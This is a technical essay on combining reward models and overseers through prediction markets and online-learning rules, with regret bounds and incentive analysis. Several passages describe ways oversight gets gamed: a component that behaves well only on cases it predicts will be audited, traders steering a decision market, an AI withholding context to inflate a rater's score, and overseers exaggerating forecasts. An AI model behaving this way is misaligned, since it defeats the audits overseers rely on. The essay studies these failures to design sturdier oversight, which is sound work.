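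Hedge is nevertheless closely related to the Kelly market. With log loss and η = 1, it gives each component a weight proportional to the product of the probabilities that the component gave to the verdicts, which is also the wealth share of a Kelly bettor when all bettors start equal. Hedge moves more slowly because its standard η is much smaller, at 0.033 for 1,000 rounds with three components. With that η and squared error as the loss, one verdict for A changes the weights of X, Y and Z from one third each to 0.336, 0.335 and 0.329, while the Kelly market moves them to 0.529, 0.353 and 0.118. The Kelly market or its squared-error counterpart is therefore the better choice when components state probabilities, and Hedge is best kept for components that can only be marked right or wrong.

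### When the best member changes

Both theorems compare the market with one component over the whole series. That is a low standard if different components are best at different times, as may happen when a chatbot's answers change during training. Suppose the audit prefers A in the first 100 comparisons and B in every one after that. X has almost all the money when the switch happens. Y overtakes it after 30 verdicts for B, but Z, now the best forecaster, doesn't take the lead until the 159th.

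The standard remedy is Fixed Share, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published in 1998. In market terms, it is a tax that every component pays after each settlement. A fraction α of each component's wealth goes into a pool, which is then divided equally. As *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) points out, setting α to 0 gives the ordinary Bayesian average, and setting it to 1 gives fixed weights. With α = 0.01, Z takes the lead after only three verdicts for B, with 59% of the money. While X is still the best, the tax adds about 0.007 nats per comparison to the market's loss.

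Fixed Share can compete with the best sequence of components, not just the best single one. For ten components, 10,000 comparisons and five changes of leader, a result from Koolen and de Rooij bounds the regret at about 56 nats if the developer sets α to suit these numbers. More generally, the regret grows like m log(T/m) for m periods with different leaders, according to *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024). For losses assumed only to lie between 0 and 1, *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) gives a bound of order √(ST log(NT/S)) for S changes, which again includes the square root of T.

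Koolen and de Rooij name two drawbacks. The developer must choose α in advance, and a poor choice adds to the regret on every comparison. The regret also keeps growing with time even if the leader stops changing. They offer a version that addresses both problems by lowering the rate of switching over time. In this setting, the tax also keeps giving money to bad components. A hostile component can still earn trust first and misuse it later, even if the market recovers quickly from changes.

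### Members that judge only some topics

A component that knows nothing about a topic can stay out of the bet. It keeps its money, and the price is the average of the predictions from the components that bet, weighted by their wealth. The proof above still works, because a component's wealth changes only in the comparisons it joins. On those comparisons, the market's total loss exceeds the component's by at most ln(1/w_i). Chernov and Vovk prove the corresponding result for all mixable losses. Researchers call such members specialists or sleeping experts. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) applies the method to weather forecasts.

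The market can do better than its best overall member when different judges are best on different topics. In the RewardBench 2 results, Skywork's model was better at spotting answers that stray from the question, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was better at mathematics. If the developer tracks each judge's wealth separately for each topic, the market does nearly as well as the best judge on each one. With ten judges and five topics, it falls behind by at most 5 × 2.3 = 11.5 nats in total, a small loss if the judges' strengths really differ. However, the developer must be able to identify the topic before the audit, and each topic needs enough audits of its own.

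Kutty and Sami (2011), in *Bounded-Regret Sequential Learning using Prediction Markets*, also let members abstain, but their members report one after another, so a later member could copy an earlier one. Each member is paid for how much its report improved the forecast, so a copy earns nothing. They compare the result with an algorithm that knows which members are honest and combines all their information, a higher standard than the best single member. To do this, they assume that honest members' reports are random samples from the true distribution. Reward models that share biases would not satisfy this assumption.

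### Numerical scores

Many reward models score single answers instead of comparing two. *The Artificial Regression Market* (Lay and Barbu, 2012) extends the market to this case. Each component spreads its money over all possible scores, with most of it near its own estimate. The price is a curve over the possible scores, and the combined score is the average of the components' estimates, weighted by wealth. Once the true score is known, each component gains or loses money according to how much it bet on that score compared with the market as a whole.

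Suppose X, Y and Z score an answer 8, 6 and 3 out of 10, and each spreads its bets in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. With equal wealth, their combined score is 5.67. If an audit scores the answer 7 and wealth updates in full, their wealth shares become 0.464, 0.464 and 0.071, and the same three estimates would now give 6.72. Lay and Barbu use a smaller step so that one bad estimate can't bankrupt a component. They also test a version that pays for bets near the true score as well as exactly on it.

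Their components were the leaves of 100 regression trees. Each leaf is a simple model that predicts a number for one region of the data. They compared the market with a random forest, which averages the trees equally. The basic market's error was significantly lower on 12 of 23 datasets and significantly higher on 3, though many of the gains were small. They also reported the error from whichever of 50 training passes did best on the test data, which understates the market's error. The market's advantage was greater when they cut the trees short, which made the components less accurate. With these shorter trees, the market reduced the error on one artificial dataset by 21% or 28%, depending on the version.

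### What learning the weights adds

Lay and Barbu's work is part of the research on artificial prediction markets, which *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes as simulated markets whose traders are programs. A related approach, machine learning markets, derives each program's bets from its attitude to risk. *Isoelastic Agents and Wealth Updates in Machine Learning Markets* (Storkey, Millin and Geras, 2012) shows that traders who maximise expected log wealth produce the weighted average and the Bayesian update, while more cautious traders produce a price that gives more weight to outcomes on which they agree.

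Storkey and colleagues built markets from the 20 trees of a random forest and tested them on seven classification datasets. Markets of cautious traders with varied attitudes to risk gave better probabilities than the ordinary forest on all seven. On the largest dataset, changing the traders' attitude to risk helped more than letting their wealth adapt. They explain that most of the trees were about equally good, and that adapting wealth matters much more when some members predict badly.

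The Bayesian update comes from settling one comparison at a time. In the experiments, the traders instead split their money across the training examples and bet on them all at once. Repeatedly settling the whole batch together moves the weights towards the best blend rather than the best single member. This could recover the gain from mixing X and Z in the earlier example, but it requires a batch of examples whose verdicts are already known.

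These results concern markets that match all bets at a single price. With a market maker such as the LMSR, the sponsor's money enters the market, so the traders' total wealth is no longer fixed and the Kelly proof does not carry over directly. *Multi-period Trading Prediction Markets with Connections to Machine Learning* (Hu and Storkey, 2014) proves a weaker result for traders who deal with a market maker one at a time. Each trade lowers the sum of the traders' risks and the market maker's cost function, and if trading continues until nobody wants to trade again, the market reaches a local minimum of that sum. This shows what the market optimises on one question but does not bound its regret over many questions.

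## Who settles the bets when answers are hard to check?

The Kelly bound covers only comparisons where someone settles the bets, and it measures agreement with whoever settles them. If a biased audit panel settles the bets, the market learns the panel's bias.

Suppose the longer of two answers is really better 40% of the time, but a hurried panel picks it 70% of the time. Component P always gives the longer answer a probability of 0.7, and component Q always gives it 0.4. Q is right about the answers, and P is right about the panel. P gains an average of 0.18 nats on Q with each audit, so after 100 audits it should be about 18 nats ahead, which leaves Q with practically no money. The theorem still holds, and the chatbot learns to pad its answers. More audits would only speed this up. (A trader might also try to influence the panel directly, a problem that real betting markets face too.)

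### When people want different things

In that example, one component was right about the answers. Now suppose 65% of people prefer a blunt answer and 35% prefer a gentle one. A panel that decides by majority picks the blunt answer every time, and a component that represents the minority goes broke without making a factual mistake. The "best component" is then the one that agrees most with the panel.

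The developer could instead settle each bet by asking one randomly chosen person. A component that forecasts 0.65 would then do best, and the price would reflect how opinion is divided. But a chatbot trained to raise its reward would still give the blunt answer every time, because 0.65 is more than 0.35.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) keeps such disagreements instead of resolving them. It uses several weighted reward models. For every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that score the first answer higher should match the fraction of annotators who prefer it. In the example, models with 65% of the weight would score the blunt answer higher. The developer trains a separate chatbot on each reward model, and can then show users a range of answers, let them choose a chatbot, or pick one at random according to the weights.

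Finding a perfect match is NP-hard, so it is infeasible in practice for large problems. But Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of models needed to reduce the mean squared mismatch to ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. They build each ensemble one model at a time, training each new model on the remaining mismatch. In their experiments, these ensembles matched the annotators more closely than the best possible single reward model could.

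This method preserves mistakes as well as values. If 30% of annotators overlook an arithmetic error, models with 30% of the weight should favour the wrong answer. A market with a careful panel would take money from those models. Halpern and colleagues accept that people may share a standard on some matters, such as safety, and a market suits those matters better. The developer has to decide which matters have a shared standard, because annotators' choices alone do not show whether a minority is mistaken or wants something different.

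### Auditing a random sample

Even a good panel can't check every output in a training run. The developer can have the panel check a random sample, as long as the sample is drawn after the components have given their forecasts and the price has been fixed.

Suppose the panel audits each case with probability q. Let d_t be the log loss of the price on case t minus the log loss of component i, both measured against the verdict the panel would give if asked. Let a_t be 1 if the panel audits the case and 0 if it doesn't. On unaudited cases, the market returns all the stakes and nobody's wealth changes. The Kelly bound therefore applies to the audited cases:

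Σ a_t d_t ≤ ln(1/w_i).

When the draw takes place, d_t is already fixed, so the expected value of a_t d_t is q times the expected value of d_t. Taking expectations on both sides and dividing by q gives

E[Σ d_t] ≤ ln(1/w_i) / q.

The sum on the left runs over all cases, audited or not. With ten equally rich members and q = 0.02, the limit is 2.303 / 0.02, or about 115 nats. That is 0.012 nats per case over 10,000 cases, with about 200 audits, but 0.115 nats per case over 1,000 cases, with about 20 audits, which is a much weaker guarantee.

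The guarantee is an average over possible draws, so an unlucky sample can do worse. It also applies separately to each component named in advance. If the draws affect which cases come up later, as they can when a chatbot trains on the price, the component that turns out best in a particular run may beat the market by more than the guarantee allows. If the developer audits dangerous requests more often than harmless ones, the same argument gives a limit on a weighted total, in which each case counts in proportion to its chance of being audited.

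Checking answers at random still gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that a proper scoring rule remains proper when multiplied by a constant, such as the probability of a check. A forecaster who knows that only one of ten scientific studies will be repeated, but not which one, should still give an honest forecast for all ten.

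However, the expected reward shrinks, which weakens the incentive to make an effort. With q = 0.02, an LMSR sponsor would have to raise b from 100 to 5,000 to keep the same expected payment for a given improvement in the forecast. Its maximum loss on an audited case would then be $3,466, though this still averages $69.3 per case across all cases. Traders would also need fifty times as much money to move the price as far.

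The bound fails if a member can tell which cases the panel will audit. Suppose ten members start with equal money and one of them, H, can tell. On audited cases, H gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.99 and the other nine give it 0.8. After 20 audits, H has 89% of the money. On unaudited cases, H then gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.01, which lowers the market's price for that verdict to about 0.10. The market loses 2.1 nats more on each of these cases than an honest member would, and H loses no money because nobody settles those bets. After about 55 such cases, the extra loss exceeds 115 nats, and it keeps growing with each further unaudited case.

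The proof fails at the multiplication by q, because the forecasts now depend on the draw. A component doesn't need access to the draw to exploit this. It may be enough to learn that the panel checks only short answers, or only answers that users complained about. The developer should therefore include every kind of case in the draw and use randomness that no component can predict.

### When the price decides what gets checked

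So far, the panel's choice of what to check has not depended on the price. But a developer might use the market to choose one of several outputs and then check only that one. Robin Hanson called this a decision market. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) shows how it can reward lying, using the example of a manager choosing between two programmers. The same numbers apply to a choice between two answers.

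Suppose one market predicts whether answer A would pass an audit, and another does the same for answer B. The price is 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B, and b is 100 in both markets. The developer uses the answer with the higher price, audits it and cancels all bets on the other. A trader believes the correct probabilities are 0.7 for A and 0.8 for B.

If the trader honestly raises A's price to 0.7, the developer still uses B, and the trader earns nothing. But if the trader also pushes B's price down to 0.65 and nobody corrects it, the developer uses A, and the trader expects to earn $2.16 from improving A's price. The trader loses nothing on the false forecast about B, because the developer cancels those bets. The developer gets an answer with a 70% chance of passing instead of 80%.

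The remedy is to give every option some chance of being used and to divide the payoffs by that chance. Let φ_a be the probability that the developer uses option a, and let s_a be the trader's expected payoff in an ordinary market on that option. The trader's expected payoff is then

Σ φ_a × (s_a / φ_a) = Σ s_a.

The probabilities cancel, so the trader can't gain by changing them. If the developer uses A 5% of the time, a payoff on A is multiplied by 20, and the trader again expects $2.16 for correcting A honestly. Pushing B down to 0.65 now loses the trader $5.42 on average.

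The table shows what this remedy costs the developer if B's true chance of passing is 0.8 and A's is 0.7. Both markets open at 0.5.

| Chance of using A | Average chance that the answer used passes | Sponsor's greatest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.775 | $277 |
| 0.05 | 0.795 | $1,386 |
| 0.001 | 0.7999 | $69,315 |

Using A less often means fewer inferior answers but raises the maximum payout. Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that the sponsor's possible loss has no limit if the probability of choosing an option can get arbitrarily close to zero. They also prove that no payment rule can make honest reporting strictly best for an option the developer will never use. Two experts who disagree only about that option would expect the same payment from any given report, so no rule can make them strictly prefer different reports. This is a serious drawback when one option is dangerous, because the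 developer must really be willing to use it sometimes.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) applies the same remedy to a market in shares. A share pays 1/φ_a dollars if the developer uses option a and the predicted outcome occurs. Traders pay for their shares in advance, so they never owe more later, but they lose what they spent on options that the developer doesn't use. The expected profit is the same as before. Both versions assume that traders care only about expected profit. A Kelly bettor would make smaller bets when payoffs become rare and large, so the remedy does not directly apply to the Kelly market.

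In simulations in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), learning agents soon reported accurately when the market chose partly at random. When it always chose the highest-rated option, the agents manipulated it, but the decisions were often still good. The agents' only incentive was their payoff. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) designs scoring rules for experts who also care which option is chosen, to offset that interest.

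A reward model cannot steer the choice if a program places its bets, but some mistakes still go unpenalized when only the chosen outputs are checked. Suppose a rich component wrongly marks down a certain kind of answer. The developer then never uses such answers, so the panel never sees them and the component never loses money for its mistake.

A panel can often judge an answer without anyone using it. The developer can then use the highest-priced answer every time and choose which answers to audit at random from all the candidates. Which answer the developer uses has no effect on which bets pay out, so bettors gain nothing by steering that choice. The developer needs to randomise which answer it uses only if the check depends on real use, for example when a program has to run on a company's live systems.

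### Paying traders by a later forecast

Some answers can't practically be audited. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests using other experts' forecasts as a stand-in for outcomes that nobody will observe. But simply paying people to agree encourages them to say what they expect others to say. Lehmann gives the example of a player who has to label a picture and recognises an Iberian lynx. If the other player probably won't recognise it, the safer answer is "lynx". Similarly, a judge who found a subtle error in a proof would have a reason not to report it if the other judges would probably miss it.

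Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, try to avoid this by paying traders according to the forecast of someone who knows more. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and make one forecast each. After each forecast, the market closes with probability α. The last trader is the reference agent, whose forecast settles the earlier bets. If the reference agent gives outcome i a probability of r_i, a trader who moved the forecast from p to p′ receives

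b Σ r_i ln(p′_i / p_i).

This is the average payment the LMSR would make if the outcomes had the probabilities r_i. If b is 100 and the reference agent gives A a probability of 0.8, a trader who moved A's price from 0.5 to 0.7 receives $16.70. Equivalently, each share of A pays 80 cents, whether or not A is better.

The last k traders, including the reference agent, receive a flat fee. Without this rule, a trader near the end could gain by exaggerating, because the reference agent would see the forecast and become more confident, and a trader earns more when the reference agent agrees confidently. If the forecast were hidden from the reference agent, the trader would instead hedge towards what an uninformed person would believe.

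Srinivasan and colleagues show that both incentives fade as the reference agent gains independent evidence that the trader lacks. A trader's expectation of the reference forecast differs from the trader's own belief by at most

¼ ((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)) (1 − δ)^k,

where k is the number of additional pieces of evidence. The constant η is the lowest probability of any possible piece of evidence, and δ measures how well the evidence distinguishes the two outcomes. If each trader's evidence points the right way 70% of the time, η is 0.3 and δ is about 0.083, so 45 more traders are enough to keep the difference below one percentage point. If the evidence is right 90% of the time, 11 are enough. With a large enough k, honest forecasting becomes an equilibrium, meaning that no trader can gain by lying if everyone else is honest.

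The proof rests on five assumptions:

- The traders are rational, care only about expected profit and know this about one another.
- They start from the same beliefs about how the evidence relates to the answer.
- Different evidence always leads to different beliefs, so later traders can work out what earlier ones saw.
- The traders' evidence is independent, given the true answer.
- Every trader has at least a minimum amount of information, and no piece of evidence is overwhelming.

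Reward models with fixed outputs violate the first assumption because they don't update on earlier forecasts. The fourth assumption is a problem even for capable AI overseers. By the standard formula for correlated votes, if judges' errors overlap as much as those of Kohli's nine, adding more judges can never provide the equivalent of more than 2.6 independent votes, far fewer than 45.

### Is such a market a bubble?

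The value of an ordinary contract depends on the audit, outside the market. In a self-resolving market, a contract pays only a later price, so the market can look like a bubble, in which people buy an asset only because they expect others to value it highly later.

Srinivasan and colleagues can reply that if all the traders are honest, the last forecast combines all their evidence and is the best estimate available. They also note that traders have little reason to coordinate on ignoring their evidence and repeating the same forecast, because nobody would improve on it and so nobody would earn anything.

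This reply answers only part of the objection. The market also has an equilibrium in which everyone swaps the meanings of A and B, and this pays exactly as much as honesty if the forecast starts at 0.5. A more likely danger is that all the judges sincerely overrate long answers. The final forecast would then overrate them too, and the market would pay the traders for the error. The flat fee also gives the last traders no reason to lie or to work hard.

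A developer can tie the price to something outside the market by giving the last k places in the trading order to trusted judges. The trader just before them has reason to be honest because they expect an honest, well-informed reference forecast, and earlier traders then have reason to be honest too. Srinivasan and colleagues mention this option. But if settling one question takes 11 or 45 trusted judges, an ordinary audit panel may well be cheaper.

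Experiments with related payment schemes have given mixed results. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of rewarding honesty without checking the truth and concluded that the evidence is too weak to recommend using them yet. Gao and others ran a simple repeated game in 2014 in which players who earned money for matching one another soon coordinated on false reports that paid better. Players on a flat wage were more truthful. However, the game made coordination easy, and telling the truth took no effort.

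Karger and others (2021) had a better result with 1,284 people recruited online. Participants whose pay depended on how closely they matched the predictions of a separate group of highly skilled forecasters were significantly more accurate than those whose pay did not depend on their answers, and about as accurate as those scored against the real outcomes. The participants probably assumed that the skilled forecasters were close to the truth, so the result supports using a better-informed reference. It does not show what would happen if the reference shared the traders' mistakes.

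### Settling on evidence

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes using evidence that people can inspect to settle bets. Its main example is a market on which of several AI models is best at a task. Traders can both bet and submit test questions with answers. An AI judge checks each submission, and anyone who disagrees can stake money on a dispute.

The market closes once it has K pieces of evidence. Let θ_i be the fraction of them that support option i, which in this example is the fraction of questions that model i answers correctly. The market then draws the winner by lottery, with probabilities

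e^(θ_i/τ) / Σ e^(θ_j/τ).

Without a lottery, a trader with a large bet on one model could swing a close result by holding back a few questions. A larger τ makes the lottery more even. Hossain and colleagues prove that a trader who holds m pieces of evidence can, by withholding some, shift the lottery probabilities it expects by at most m/(τK) in total.

The protection makes the price less informative. Suppose K is 100 and one trader holds 10 pieces of evidence. Limiting the shift to 0.1 requires a τ of at least 1. If model A then answers 80% of the questions correctly and model B answers 20%, A wins the lottery only 65% of the time. Even if A gets everything right and B gets everything wrong, A's chance of winning is only 73%. The price could therefore be near 0.65 even when the evidence for A is overwhelming. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the organiser can ignore the lottery and look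 directly at the evidence. A developer training a chatbot would then do better to use the evidence scores, rather than the market price, as the reward.

The market encourages submissions by lowering b as the quality of the evidence improves and giving the submitter the benefit. The expected reward is largest when the market is most uncertain. If a submission lowers b from 100 to 90, a submitter who agrees with the forecast and leaves it unchanged expects to earn $6.93 when the price is 0.5, but only $1.99 when it is 0.95.

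The theorem covers traders who withhold evidence but not those who fabricate it. The AI judge has to detect fabricated or misleading evidence, so it takes over much of the audit panel's role, and the market can learn the judge's biases just as it could learn the panel's. Hossain and colleagues argue that checking an answer is usually easier than producing one. That is plausible for a mathematics question with a definite solution, but less so for a question about tone or long-term harm.

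### Letting people value the information

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, leave the final judgement to a human rater but try to make sure the rater is well informed first. If raters judge the value of each piece of information as soon as they see it, an AI can gain by giving them only part of the relevant information.

Suppose a rater gives an event a probability of 0.1. A striking claim would raise this to 0.4, but the same claim with its proper context would raise it only to 0.2. A rater who saw only the claim would estimate that it improved the forecast by 0.31 nats, while a rater who saw both would estimate an improvement of 0.04 nats. An AI rewarded according to the rater's estimate therefore earns more by leaving out the context.

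Their remedy is to delay the valuation. One copy of the AI offers information, a second copy may add to it or correct it, and so on until no copy expects to gain by adding more. After each step, the organiser records what the rater would decide. At the end, the rater uses everything learned to estimate how much each step improved the decision, and each copy receives that amount minus the cost of its information. In the example, the rater ends at 0.2 and sees that moving from 0.1 to 0.4 made the forecast worse by 0.05 nats, while the copy that supplied the context improved it by 0.09 nats. The delayed valuation therefore rewards copies for correcting misleading claims rather than making them.

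Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, in equilibrium, the first copy gives whichever piece of information looks most valuable on its own, out of those that no later copy can profitably challenge. The later copies add nothing, because the threat of correction is enough to discipline the first. The proof assumes that the rater updates beliefs perfectly, which human raters don't.

The best information may still never appear. In one of Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's counterexamples, a cheap argument correctly shows that the rater should change a decision, but a second cheap argument seems to refute it. A third argument would expose the flaw in the refutation, but nobody would pay for it because it costs 100 to produce, far more than the decision is worth. The first copy expects the refutation, so it does not offer the correct argument. The researchers hope to prove that the resulting loss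 never exceeds the cost of defending the truth, but they have not yet done so. Even that limit would allow a large loss when an answer is easy to attack and expensive to defend.

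## Do overseers have a reason to say what they believe?

A fixed reward model gives the same score to the same answer whatever happens to its money. People and AI agents that judge answers may behave differently, because they may care how much their judgement will count later, whether for pay, for reputation or to shape the chatbot. If exaggeration brings more influence than honesty, such an overseer has a reason to exaggerate. (Developers can create the same problem in a reward model by retraining it to win a larger share of the market.)

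The Kelly bound gives no protection here, because it compares the price with what the overseers report, not with what they believe.

### When exaggeration pays

Under the wealth rule, settlement multiplies an overseer's share by r/m if A wins and by (1 − r)/(1 − m) if B wins, where r is the reported probability of A and m is the price. Suppose an overseer with too little money to affect the price believes that A has a probability of 0.6, and the price is 0.5. Reporting 0.6 multiplies its expected share by

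0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04.

Reporting certainty multiplies the overseer's expected share by 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2, with a 40% risk of losing everything. The expected share is linear in the report r, so an overseer who wants to maximize it should report 0 or 1 whenever its belief differs from the price. Capping reports at 0.99 barely reduces this incentive, since reporting the cap still multiplies the expected share by 1.196.

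A Kelly bettor doesn't report certainty when it is unsure, because it maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If it believes the probability is 0.6, reporting 0.6 raises the expected logarithm by 0.020, while reporting even 0.7 lowers it by 0.002. After ten such comparisons, an overseer who always reports certainty has an expected share 6.2 times its starting share, against 1.5 times for an honest overseer, but also a 99.4% chance of having nothing. A program that places Kelly bets on an overseer's behalf doesn't prevent exaggeration, because it can only use the probability that the overseer reports.

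Richer overseers have less reason to exaggerate, because their own bets move the price against them. Suppose the other reports average 0.5 and an overseer believes 0.6. It maximizes its expected share of the money after one comparison by reporting 1 if it holds a tenth of the money, 0.65 if it holds a third, 0.6 if it holds about half, and 0.56 if it holds 90%.

Forecasters have a strong incentive to misreport when only the most accurate one wins anything. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which Alice correctly puts an event at 0.5, Bob says 0.9 and Charlie says 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice can win only by reporting a more extreme number than theirs, such as 0 or 1. The winner of Kaggle's 2017 March Mania forecasting contest admitted to skewing predictions.

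Rules that shift weight gradually reduce the incentive to misreport but don't remove it. In *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) examine a standard rule that multiplies each overseer's weight by 1 − η × loss, where η is a small learning rate, and then divides by the total weight to get shares. In their example, one overseer believes 0.5 and all the others report 0. With three overseers, squared error as the loss and η = 0.3, the first overseer maximizes its expected share by reporting about 0.52. It gains by reporting above 0.5 because the other two lose weight if the event happens, so accuracy raises its share more in that case.

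### A rule that makes honesty optimal

Freeman and colleagues avoid this problem by borrowing from wagering mechanisms, which Lambert and others introduced in 2008. In these mechanisms, each participant reports a probability and stakes some money, and the organiser divides the stakes according to accuracy, without adding or keeping any money.

In the version that Freeman and colleagues use, each overseer stakes a fraction η of its share w_i. If ℓ_i is its loss and ℓ̄ is the average loss weighted by everyone's shares, its new share is

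w_i (1 − η(ℓ_i − ℓ̄)).

Overseers with below-average losses gain share, the others lose share, and the shares still add up to one. With η = 0.5 and squared error, one verdict for A changes the shares of X, Y and Z from a third each to 0.377, 0.352 and 0.272.

An overseer's own loss also enters ℓ̄, but only in proportion to its share, so its new share is a fixed amount minus ηw_i(1 − w_i) times its own loss. It therefore maximises its expected share by minimising its expected loss, and if the loss comes from a proper scoring rule, it does that by reporting what it believes. The table uses the earlier example of a small overseer who believes 0.6 while everyone else reports 0.5.

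| Report | Expected share under the wealth rule | Change in expected log share under the wealth rule | Expected share under Freeman and colleagues' rule, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | × 1.04 | +0.020 | × 1.005 |
| 0.8 | × 1.12 | −0.085 | × 0.985 |
| 1 | × 1.20 | minus infinity | × 0.925 |

The regret bound again follows from the fact that no share can exceed one. The best overseer starts with 1/N and ends with 1/N times the product of its factors 1 − η(ℓ_i − ℓ̄). Taking logarithms and using ln(1 − x) ≥ −x − x², which holds for x up to 1/2, gives

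regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT.

Setting η = √(ln N / T) makes this 2√(T ln N), or about 303 for ten overseers and 10,000 comparisons. That equals the bound for Hedge but is far above the 1.15 that a market can guarantee for squared error when everyone is honest. Freeman and colleagues left open whether any rule that makes honesty optimal can close that gap.

The rule still rewards honesty if the panel audits only a random sample. The argument used for the Kelly market now gives a limit on expected regret of 2√(T ln N / q), where q is the chance of an audit. With q = 0.02, this limit is about 0.21 per comparison, which is of little use as a guarantee because always reporting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25.

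The rule may perform much better in practice than the bound guarantees. Freeman and colleagues tested it on forecasts of American football games from a contest on the website FiveThirtyEight. They drew groups of forecasters from the 302 people who had predicted all 267 games of the 2018–19 season. Their rule was about as accurate as the standard multiplicative rule, though Hedge beat both. All the rules received the same forecasts, which people had made under FiveThirtyEight's contest rules, so the test doesn't show whether the new rule makes people more honest.

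### Asking one overseer at a time

A developer may not be able to get every overseer's opinion on every comparison. Under Freeman and colleagues' second rule, the developer consults one overseer, chosen at random with probabilities close to the current shares, and divides that overseer's loss by the probability of choosing them. Every overseer gets a small extra chance of being chosen, which keeps the result of this division from becoming too large. Honesty is optimal under this rule, but the regret bound for N overseers and T comparisons is 2(4T)^(2/3)(N ln N)^(1/3). With ten overseers, that is about 0.14 per comparison even after a million comparisons.

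*On the Price of Exact Truthfulness in Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2024) constructs sequences on which this rule's regret does grow as fast as T^(2/3). *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) modifies the rule to get nearly the best possible regret. On the FiveThirtyEight data, the original rule was only slightly worse than a standard method that ignores incentives.

### Overseers who plan ahead

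Both of Freeman and colleagues' rules make honesty optimal only for an overseer who looks no further than its share in the next round. In their counterexample, an overseer who looks two rounds ahead does slightly better by reporting 0.699 when it believes 0.7. Its later gains are largest when its share is near one half, so it accepts a small loss of accuracy to keep its share slightly steadier. The benefit is about a millionth of the total influence with η = 0.5, but Freeman and colleagues could not rule out larger ones.

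Frongillo and colleagues allow some dishonesty but limit its size. They proved that under Hedge with squared error and a learning rate η below 1/4, any report more than 4η from the forecaster's belief is worse for that forecaster than some other report, whatever the other forecasters do. With ten forecasters and 10,000 comparisons, η is about 0.015, so someone who believes 0.6 has no reason to report anything outside 0.54 to 0.66. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) notes that this margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of comparisons. The limit holds for forecasters who value influence in any mixture of future rounds, and Frongillo and colleagues show that regret measured against the forecasters' beliefs still grows only with √T. The Kelly market has no such limit, because it updates shares much faster.

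Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025) use lotteries to achieve exact honesty in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*. For each past comparison, their rule draws one expert at random and gives it a penalty point with probability 1/2 + ℓ/4, where ℓ is that expert's loss. The rule then follows the expert with the fewest points and redraws all the lotteries before the next choice. An expert's report affects only its own chance of a penalty, and honesty minimises that chance, so lying cannot improve its prospects in any later round. The regret grows roughly with √(TN), which is worse than Hedge when there are many experts, but Komiyama and colleagues suspect that no exactly truthful rule can avoid this.

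Both results assume that experts treat the comparisons as independent. An overseer who is still learning the audit panel's habits would not, because each verdict helps them predict the next one.

### Human labellers who want influence

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, applied similar ideas to training language models. In their game, N labellers see a batch of prompts in each round, with two responses to each. Every labeller has a private probability that the first response is better and reports either that probability or a different one. The system averages the reports by weight and trains the model on the result. It then learns the correct answers and multiplies each labeller's weight by

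1 − α × (the labeller's mean squared error in that round).

Each labeller wants the largest total weight over all rounds. If a labeller believes the probability is b and reports r, the expected squared error is (r − b)² + b(1 − b). This is smallest when r = b, so honest reporting maximises the labeller's expected weight. With α = (2/3)√(2 ln N / T), Hao and Duan prove that regret is at most 3√(T ln N / 2), or about 322 for N = 10 labellers and T = 10,000 rounds.

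Hao and Duan also prove that three common methods can have regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Suppose one labeller is always right and nine are always certain of the wrong answer. Plain averaging gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1, so it loses 0.81 per round while the best labeller loses nothing. The median does worse because it follows the nine. The third method estimates each labeller's reliability from how well the labellers agree, without using the correct answers. It can give the wrong majority nearly all the weight, and it rewards labellers for copying the majority. Only Hao and Duan's rule uses the verified answers, so the comparison is uneven.

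Whether the median encourages honesty depends on what the labellers want. If they want the final figure to be close to their own belief, they have no reason to misreport. Hao and Duan's 2024 paper instead assumes that each labeller wants its own report to be the one chosen. They can then all settle on the same arbitrary number, because a labeller who reports a different number has no chance of being chosen.

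Their own proof of honesty is similarly limited. It covers labellers who want a large raw weight, as they might if it determined their pay. But a labeller's influence over the model depends on their share of the total weight, and Freeman and colleagues' example shows that the same kind of update can reward misreporting when labellers care about their share. A developer whose overseers want influence would do better to use Freeman and colleagues' rule.

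### What the experiments found

The 2024 simulations used Reddit posts and randomly generated labellers. Average regret fell towards zero under the new rule, but not under averaging or the median. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) added more tests. In one simulation with five labellers, the best was always within 0.1 of the correct answer and the worst was off by at least 0.75. After 500 rounds of 20 prompts, the best labeller had more than 90% of the weight. When the system asked only one labeller per round, the best labeller's chance of being selected was close to 80% after 2,500 rounds.

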